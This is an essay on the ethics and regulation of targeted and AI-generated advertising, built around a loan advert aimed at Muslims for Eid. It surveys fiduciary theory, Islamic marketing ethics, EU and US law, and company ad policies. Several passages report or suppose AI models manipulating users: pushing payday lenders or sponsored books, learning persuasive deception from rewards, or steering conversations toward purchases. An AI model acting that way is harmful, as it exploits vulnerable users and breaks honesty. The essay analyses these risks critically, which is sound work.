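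The law already regulates people whose knowledge gives them power over others. A doctor may use a patient's secrets to treat her but not to sell her things. Khan and Pozen explain in *Symposium A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that the legal scholar Jack Balkin wants Facebook, Google and similar companies, which he calls *information fiduciaries*, to owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers.

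If a platform inferred the customer's religion from her use of a prayer app, a duty of loyalty would forbid it to use that inference to help a lender weaken her resolve. It would therefore have to reject Version B, but Version A would raise no problem. Version C is less clear because care for the customer might seem to justify keeping a bad loan from her, yet a loyal lawyer tells a client about an option and advises against it.

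In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) object to the idea partly because they think it encourages complacency about the platforms' power and business models. They also argue that directors would still have to put shareholders' interests above users'. Andrew Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that they greatly overstate the conflict.

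Tuch seems right that the conflict is manageable, since shareholders cannot demand profits that a company could only earn by breaking the law. The worry about complacency is harder to answer, because a platform could fully obey a duty of loyalty and still know the religion of everyone in the country. Balkin's proposal would require powerful companies to use their knowledge well, while Pettit's theory also gives a reason to question whether they should have it.

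### Islamic marketing ethics

Muslim scholars of marketing have written their own rules for such cases. Anwar and Saeed (1996), in *Promotional Tools of Marketing*, start from a verse in the Qur'an that permits trade and forbids riba. They accept advertising if both its purpose and its methods agree with Islam. It must disclose terms in full and avoid exaggeration and stereotypes, and it must not encourage extravagance or promote a forbidden product. They cite a saying of the Prophet that the one who forbade drinking alcohol also forbade selling it.

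If interest is forbidden, the same reasoning rules out Version A for Muslims, however clear its terms. Anwar and Saeed differ most from the other views on this point, since under those views an advertisement's acceptability depends mainly on whether its terms are clear. By their standards, Version B is worse because it uses religion to promote the forbidden product and may encourage a family to spend beyond its means.

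In a note at the end of their article, they ask non-Muslim marketers to take special precautions with products not meant for Muslims, which gives Version C some support. But they want marketers to do this openly, by classifying products as lawful or unlawful, as Malaysia does with meat. A label on the loan would let each customer apply the rule herself, whereas Version C classifies the customers without telling them anything.

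In *Islamic Marketing Ethics and Its Impact on Customer Satisfaction*, a paper on Islamic banks, Hassan, Chachi and Latiff (2008) put more weight on the customer's free and independent judgement. They consider appeals to emotion and fear partly coercive. They also mention the Prophet's ban on sales made under constraint, which might cover a loan to a parent who has three days left to find a sheep.

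Anwar and Saeed may disagree with Hassan and colleagues about an interest-free loan sold with the same line about faith. Anwar and Saeed want advertising in Muslim societies to express Islamic values, so they could welcome a modest message about providing for one's family. They dislike advertisements that play on fears and desires, but they do not ban emotional appeals outright. Hassan and colleagues do, and a reminder of religious duty just before a festival is an emotional appeal even when the product is lawful.

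A larger disagreement is about who the rules are for. Hassan and colleagues repeat the claim that Islamic ethics leaves marketers no room for ambiguous interpretation. Jafari and Sandıkcı reject this way of thinking because Muslims understand even basic ideas such as *halal* (lawful) in different and sometimes contradictory ways. They were answering Noha El-Bassiouny, who had written in 2014 that Muslims have a distinct way of life and need marketing built on religious values. El-Bassiouny replied in *Where is “Islamic marketing” heading?* (2016), appealing to the diversity of marketing thought in general. *Islamic marketing* takes a third position, that the field is one wave within ordinary marketing, led by both Muslims and non-Muslims.

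The dispute over bank interest shows that Jafari and Sandıkcı have the better case on the facts. If they are right, Version A does not wrong a Muslim who accepts ordinary loans, and a lender that followed Anwar and Saeed strictly would be imposing one reading of Islam on her. But Jafari and Sandıkcı describe how Muslims live, and Anwar and Saeed could reply that a rule still applies when many people break it. A lender cannot settle that dispute, but it can state clearly that the loan carries interest, which Muslims on both sides have reason to want.

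### Where the verdicts differ

| View | Version A | Version B | Version C | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer sovereignty | Acceptable | Acceptable if the terms are true | Regrettable, but the lender may do it | Truth and freedom to refuse |
| Kantian respect | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong, but less serious | Consent |
| Consequentialism | Good if most borrowers gain | Depends on regret and lost trust | Usually worse than A | Welfare |
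| Virtue ethics and TARES | Acceptable if the lender believes in the loan | Wrong | Usually wrong | Character and motive |
| Recognition | Acceptable but incomplete | Wrong | Wrong | Standing of the group |
| Freedom from domination, with loyalty | Acceptable, though the power remains | Wrong | Wrong | Power |
| Anwar and Saeed | Wrong when shown to Muslims | Wrong | Partly justified | Whether the product is lawful |

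Changing one detail at a time shows what each view depends on. If the advertisement gave the borrower's repayment as £400 when the true figure is £444, it would be wrong on every view. Truth is the only requirement the views share, although they differ on whether an accurate but misleading message meets it.

Suppose the customer has asked not to see loans with interest. Version C then does what she wants, and the objections from consent, recognition and power mostly disappear. The consequentialist may still worry about a setting the customer chose years ago and has forgotten.

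If the interest were £400 instead of £44, the consequentialist would probably object to Version A, and so would the virtuous lender, who could hardly recommend such a loan to a friend. A strict defender of consumer sovereignty would not object, as long as the terms stated the price clearly.

Suppose instead that the lender put the text of Version B on a billboard near a mosque. The billboard would need no personal data, so Balkin's duty of loyalty would not apply and Pettit's concern would be much weaker. The complaint about recognition would be at least as strong, because the whole neighbourhood would see a company using Islam to sell a loan that charges interest. Muslims who object could also protest together, as opponents of the Uptown cigarette did.

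Consumer sovereignty permits Version B, and consequentialism permits it only if few borrowers regret the loan. The other views reject it for such different reasons that a lender can be fairly confident it is wrong without choosing between them. The views also nearly agree on the arrangement suggested earlier for the furniture shop, which shows everyone both ways of paying and includes a setting that hides the loan. Anwar and Saeed would still object to advertising the loan to Muslims, and a lender might object to the cost of the interest-free plan.

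### When the persuader is software serving millions

Most of these theories assume a human persuader with motives and some relationship to the customer. If a system wrote Version B after trying thousands of lines, there may be no copywriter whose character anyone could judge. The software cannot believe in the loan or recommend it to a sister. But Baker and Martinson already blame workplace culture more than individual wrongdoing, so their approach can extend to the company. An honest company would track how its borrowers fare as well as how many it has, and would give somebody the authority to stop a profitable campaign.

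Kantians need to know whose plan the advertisement carries out. Because people disagree about whether software can have intentions, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, suggest looking at what produced the behaviour, which could be examples in the training data, rewards during training, or instructions.

Different people are responsible for the line about faith, depending on which of the three sources it came from. If the lender told the model to write for Muslims, the lender planned the line. If the platform rewarded the model for each completed loan, the platform's engineers chose an objective that such a line could serve. If the model only imitated old Ramadan advertisements, perhaps nobody planned the line, but whoever reads the results and leaves it running adopts it. Jones and Bergen's distinction between incidental and strategic deception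 suggests a test. Engineers could change the reward, for example by rewarding the model for loans that borrowers still approve of six months later, and see whether the line disappears.

For a consequentialist, the harm grows with the number of recipients. In the example with an average loss of £100, Version B leaves people £600 worse off in total for every 1,000 recipients, or £6 million for ten million. Scale also makes one kind of harm harder to measure. A company can compare borrowers who saw Version A with those who saw Version B, but if the campaign damages trust in lenders generally, both groups are affected and the comparison won't show the damage.

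The relationship matters most for the duty of loyalty. A stranger who advertises a loan owes the customer honesty, while an assistant that has helped her plan the family budget for Eid is closer to an accountant and owes her loyalty as well. If the same company owns the assistant and sells the advertising, it would need to decide which of its products may use what she told the assistant, and inform her.

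Recognition is hardest to attribute to software, since no person at the company has noticed her. The nearest substitute is to have Muslims who disagree with one another help decide which religious appeals the system may use. Anwar and Saeed propose something similar, a council of marketers, company leaders and religious experts that would write a code of conduct. Hassan and colleagues describe a good seller as someone who feels accountable to God. Software does not feel accountable, so such a council would have to approve types of message in advance. It should also publish its disagreements so that it does not present one reading of the rule as everyone's.

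Someone worried about domination would object that each customer sees only her own version. A woman who receives Version B cannot tell that her neighbour received Version A, and a man covered by Version C is shown nothing, so he has nothing to cite in a complaint. A public record of all the versions and their intended audiences would let them compare how each was treated. Defenders of consumer sovereignty have reason to want the same record, since a borrower can judge the line about faith much better once she knows that the lender left it out for everyone else.

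## What laws and company rules allow

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to keep a public record of this kind. The record must include each advertisement, who paid for it, and the main criteria used to target or exclude particular groups. If the lender had chosen its audiences itself, the record would show that Version B went to Muslims and that Version C left them out. But if the platform's software found by trial and error that a line about faith works on certain people, there may be no "Muslim" criterion to publish.

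### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that two additional bans, on sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, apply from December 2, 2026. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps points (a) and (b), the two older bans that matter for advertising.

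Point (a) covers manipulative techniques and applies only if four conditions are all met. Suppose the lonely man who sees the line about friends lives in an EU country. His case meets one condition, that somebody supplies or uses an AI system, because the platform supplies one and the shop uses it.

The ban applies only if the system also uses a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of highly persuasive messages tailored with someone's personal data. No human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". Citing the paper by Carroll and colleagues, the Commission says a system may learn such techniques from its training data or because they earn it a reward. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider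 has taken precautions against significant harm. A label is not a complete defence, because the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist.

The technique must also seriously impair the man's ability to make an informed decision and lead him to a choice he would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider the average member of the system's target group, but the European Commission lets them consider the particular individual when messages are closely personalised. That helps here because the line about friends may have no effect on most readers.

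Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Financial harm counts, and authorities look at how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Buying a £900 sofa that the man can pay off in a year probably doesn't cause enough harm. The Commission's advertising example is a chatbot that exploits users' emotional dependency or other weaknesses to push them into very harmful financial decisions. In tests by Maier and colleagues, some models promoted payday lenders to a user in distress, which is much closer to the Commission's example than any sofa advertisement is.

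Point (b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The harm must also be significant. The Act's preamble gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples, so the Muslim customer may qualify. Loneliness fits the list poorly, since people in any social or economic position can be lonely.

Most personalised advertising falls outside both bans. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission does not consider it manipulative in itself, as long as it avoids the forbidden techniques and does not exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways. In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission advises authorities to read the bans narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans took effect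 in February 2025. A year later, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Sensitive data and unfair practices

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act is much easier to apply because it doesn't require proof of harm. It forbids online platforms to show people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as religion, ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation, even if the user consents. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a privacy think tank, notes that the EU's top court also treats data as sensitive if someone could infer a sensitive trait from it with sufficient likelihood.

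Version B breaks this rule if it runs on a platform, because the lender selects people whom software has inferred to be Muslim. The rule applies less clearly to Version C, since the lender withholds an advertisement. But the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids using data about religion for either purpose without explicit consent or another narrow exception. EU law therefore favours asking customers about their religion over inferring it.

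Recommendation software that represents people as unlabelled lists of numbers is harder to judge. If one of the numbers correlates closely with religion, the court's reasoning could make it sensitive data. But someone would first have to discover the correlation, and the platform has little reason to look for it.

Directive 2005/29 on unfair commercial practices applies to almost any seller, whether or not it uses AI. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that could lead the average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise make. The average consumer means someone reasonably well informed and careful, and courts take social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. The Commission notes in its AI guidelines that even accurate information can mislead if the seller presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. This matters for Version B, where the full price appears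 only on the second screen. From November 20, 2026, new EU consumer credit rules also require loan advertisements to warn that borrowing costs money.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive predates the data economy, influencer marketing and personalisation. The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and companies would then have 12 months to prepare.

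EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the proposal would forbid all traders, not only platforms, to run a website or app in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Article 12 would also extend the ban on profiling with sensitive data to all traders, which would settle any doubt about whether it covers a shop's own chatbot. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

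The Commission had also considered a more general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Its impact assessment included this ban in the preferred option, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 does not contain it. Loneliness is not a category of sensitive data, so a platform that profiled the lonely man as lonely would not break Article 12 unless the profile also revealed something about his health.

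The general rule on unfair practices might still protect him, depending on who counts as vulnerable. The 2005 directive mentions infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough for protection. Both readings are possible, because the new wording includes loneliness in principle but requires someone to show that it impaired his judgement. That could be hard to show for a man who compared three sofas before buying one, since he might seem to have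 judged well.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, also objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Companies would mostly have to let users turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling. The Commission rejected turning these features off by default, partly because that would disrupt business models. Among people in its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted the features off unless users opt in. A setting that hides loans would also leave the work to users.

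### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no general law against manipulative advertising, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. If many Muslims would take Version B to mean that their religion approves of the loan, the message could be deceptive even though every figure in it is correct.

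The FTC considers a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A customer's shame at breaking her rule against interest would therefore not ordinarily be enough, while a small financial loss to each of many people could be.

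The First Amendment protects truthful advertising, so a court would probably strike down a law against naming a religion in an advertisement. Private companies are free to adopt such a rule, because the amendment restricts only government.

Since June 2026, New York has required anyone who produces an advertisement with a *synthetic performer* to disclose it conspicuously. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that looks like a human performer but not like any identifiable one. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The duty applies only to those who actually know about the performer, so an advertiser would have a good defence in a case like Finji's, where software altered an advertisement without the publisher seeing the result.

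From August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act requires labels on *deep fakes*, which it defines as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. Under this definition, a picture of an invented grandmother pouring tea may not need a label, because she doesn't resemble a particular real person.

Disclosing that the grandmother is synthetic does not make everything she says acceptable. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quotes a vice-president of the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, who says that an avatar "cannot have used a product" and experienced its benefits. The article follows a *New York Times* investigation that found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements. By this reasoning, the grandmother may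 not tell viewers that her back has stopped hurting since she bought the sofa, although she may pour tea beside it. An "AI-generated" label would not help, because the claim would still be false. She could read a real customer's review if the advertisement made clear whose it was.

The Division can only recommend changes, though it can refer a company to the FTC if the company refuses to make them. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned testimonials attributed to people who do not exist.

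### China's rules on religion and algorithms

China regulates both the software and the religious content. Under rules in force since 2022, companies that use recommendation algorithms must let people turn off personalisation and choose or delete the tags that describe them, and may not design algorithms that lead users to spend excessively. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content.

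The right to delete tags goes further than most Western law in one respect, because a woman could remove a tag that marks her as Muslim without leaving the service. The right would not help her if the software represented her only with numbers, since there would be no tag to delete.

China's Advertising Law bans ads that discriminate by religion or ethnicity, and the country's religious affairs regulations forbid commercial promotion in the name of religion. The second rule would clearly prohibit Version B. It might also prohibit an ad for an interest-free plan that mentions Eid, which many Muslims would welcome. The Chinese state also tightly controls religious practice, so the rule is weak evidence that the state respects believers.

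### OpenAI's advertising policies

Company rules can restrict more than the law does. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, limit where advertisements appear in ChatGPT and what they contain.

OpenAI does not place advertisements in conversations focused on contentious social, cultural or identity issues. It also excludes conversations that reveal personal vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. This voluntary policy therefore protects the lonely man more than Article 12 of the proposed EU law would.

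The protection has gaps. OpenAI says that a passing reference does not necessarily exclude a conversation from advertising, so the man may still see advertisements if he mentions that nobody visits but is mainly asking about sofas. The rule also covers only the conversation in which an advertisement would appear, and OpenAI can use past chats to choose the advertisement. He might write about his loneliness on Monday and see no advertisements, then ask about furniture on Thursday and see one chosen partly from Monday's chat.

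OpenAI's content rules prohibit advertisements that "meaningfully" refer to sensitive social issues, including race, religion, immigration and gender identity. Claims must be truthful, and comparisons with other products must have a basis. OpenAI currently bans all alcohol advertising, which protects people who abstain for religious reasons without anyone having to identify them. It considers personal loan advertisements case by case, and only from approved advertisers in the United States. Elsewhere, it prohibits financial advertising unless it approves an exception.

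Language models and other classifiers do most of the reviewing. They check each advertisement and the page it links to before it can run, and people review some cases that are risky or that the software is unsure about. A model can easily spot a bottle of wine, but it is much harder to decide whether a line about family and duty refers "meaningfully" to religion, especially when the advertisement never uses the word "religion".

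OpenAI revised its advertising policies seven times between March and November 2026. In April it began allowing advertisements in some conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, though it still excludes sensitive ones. A user in the United States who asks how to pay for a sofa could now see a loan advertisement. In September OpenAI clarified that it may decline advertisements that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. OpenAI may have had good reasons for these changes, but its customers did not get to vote on them.

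### The promise that advertisements do not influence answers

OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps the two visibly separate. Conversations do influence which advertisements appear. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the software matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with advertisements. For example, someone researching recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and cannot read the chats.

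Users can see why an advertisement appeared, delete their advertising data and turn off personalisation. On the free plan they can also opt out of advertisements altogether, but they then get fewer free messages a day. Someone who keeps the advertisements may therefore do so only because they need the messages.

The promise could fail even if no advertiser paid to influence an answer. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on how much money conversations bring in, the model might learn to steer people towards topics that attract advertisers, or to ask questions that make a purchase seem like the natural next step. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but a rule that only stops advertisers from influencing answers would not prevent it.

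OpenAI says advertising has done no damage, citing evidence that consumer trust measures have not changed and that few people dismiss the advertisements. Neither measure would reveal a subtle bias, just as satisfaction ratings did not reveal the steering in the e-book experiment.

*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot check the promise without access to the training data and methods. It recommends regular independent audits, a strict separation between the staff who optimise advertising and those who align the model, and a ban on paid influence over answers. It also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, less than two years before the company announced its first test of ads.

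The existing outside checks on OpenAI's promise are indirect. Because the promise is public, the FTC could treat it as deception if it proved false, and EU authorities could treat it as a misleading practice, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep it. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and search engines, but these audits check compliance with that law, not whether a chatbot's answers are impartial. The test proposed earlier, in which an auditor assigns sponsorship at random and compares the descriptions, would check the promise much more directly, but no law described here requires it.

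### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta's advertising standards allow an advertisement to name a religion but not to imply that the advertiser knows the reader's religion. A butcher can write "Halal lamb for Eid" but not "As a Muslim, you'll want our lamb." In 2022 Meta removed targeting options that referred to religious practices, race, health and similar subjects. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements in most countries, but it says it excludes conversations about such subjects. These rules do not stop delivery software from learning which people respond to a picture with a crescent in it.

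Google's policy on personalised advertising bars advertisers from targeting people by religious belief, ethnicity or personal hardship, including money troubles. It restricts who advertisers can target more than what their advertisements can say. A lender may not target an advertisement for an Eid loan at people Google infers are Muslim, but it could still place the advertisement beside an article about Eid.

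In February 2026, Anthropic rejected advertising in its chatbot Claude. It said in a post called *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would carry no sponsored links, and that advertisers would not influence its answers or place products in them. This removes the conflict of interest inside Anthropic's own app but gives up income that could pay for free access. The policy does not cover everything businesses build with Anthropic's models, and a Claude model was among those that pushed sponsored books in the e-book experiment.

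### The rules applied to three cases

Suppose three messages run in both the EU and the United States. The first is the picture of the full room with the line "For people whose door is always open", labelled as sponsored and personalised. The second is Version B of the Eid loan advert. In the third, a shop's assistant praises a loan and mentions the interest-free plan without enthusiasm, but says nothing false.

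| Rule | Labelled identity appeal | Eid loan for inferred Muslims | Underselling the rival plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Lawful | Unlawful only if significant harm is likely | Unlawful only if significant harm is likely |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | Lawful unless the profile reveals a sensitive trait | Unlawful on a platform | Lawful if the slant is the same for everyone |
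| EU unfair-practices law | Lawful | Possibly misleading | Possibly misleading |
| US ban on deception | Lawful | Unlawful if it misleads Muslims about the loan | Unlawful if the overall impression misleads |
| OpenAI's policies | Acceptable in most conversations | Banned | Would break the promise if payment caused the slant |

Almost none of these rules restrict the identity appeal. It is true and labelled, and buying a sofa rarely does anyone serious financial harm. If the appeal makes a woman feel more strongly that she is someone who ought to entertain, no rule in the table counts that change as an injury. This may be right, since regulators who policed changes in self-image would have to judge most advertising. But it means that companies alone decide how to handle the effects that Summers and colleagues studied.

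Several rules apply to the Eid loan ad, each because of a different feature. If the lender shows the ad to everyone, the problem under Article 26(3) disappears. If the lender also puts the full price on the first screen, the case under unfair-practices law becomes much weaker. The ad would still use people's faith to sell something many of them believe is forbidden, and the only Western rule in the table against that is OpenAI's policy.

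The assistant's slanted description is the hardest to prove. EU law and the FTC's approach both allow a regulator to consider the overall impression, so accurate sentences are no defence. However, an investigator who reads one conversation cannot tell whether the recommendation is the assistant's honest assessment, because the slant becomes visible only across many conversations. If the shop earns more from the loan and its assistant learned the slant from sales data, there may be no outside payment to disclose and no written instruction to find.

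### Whether these exclusions silence minority businesses

OpenAI's rule against references to religion stops the Eid loan ad, but it could also stop ads from a halal butcher, who has to mention Islam to explain what he sells. A hairdresser who specialises in Black hair and a publisher of Jewish children's books have the same difficulty, while businesses that serve the majority rarely need to name an identity. A reviewer will probably see a furniture shop's Christmas sale as seasonal but its Eid sale as religious.

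When a company treats an identity as a risky subject, people with that identity can lose income even if nobody intended it. In 2021 the news organisation The Markup reported that Google blocked advertisers from using the phrase "Black Lives Matter" to find YouTube videos for their advertisements. The American advertisers who refused to buy time on minority radio stations also kept money away from minority media, whatever their reasons.

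In OpenAI's defence, the rule restricts only advertisements. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a halal butcher can still find one in the ordinary answer, and the butcher pays nothing to appear there. People also tell a chatbot things they would not tell a shop, and an advertisement that names their religion beside such a conversation could make them feel exposed. A simple rule is also easier for automated reviewers to apply than one that requires them to distinguish respectful advertisements from exploitative ones.

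This defence works better for the limits on placement than for the limits on content. No business has a strong claim to appear beside an argument about immigration, and a conversation about Eid recipes is not obviously contentious. But the butcher cannot describe his meat without mentioning the forbidden subject. The word "meaningfully" might allow "halal chicken, delivered on Friday", but a small shop cannot plan a campaign around how a classifier may interpret one word.

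OpenAI already approves some health and financial advertisers case by case. It could do the same for businesses whose products help people keep a religious or cultural commitment. This would admit the butcher and still exclude the lender. The review would cost money, and small shops might find the paperwork a burden. A cheaper first step would be to publish how often reviewers reject advertisements that mention Eid, Diwali or Hanukkah, compared with those that mention Christmas.
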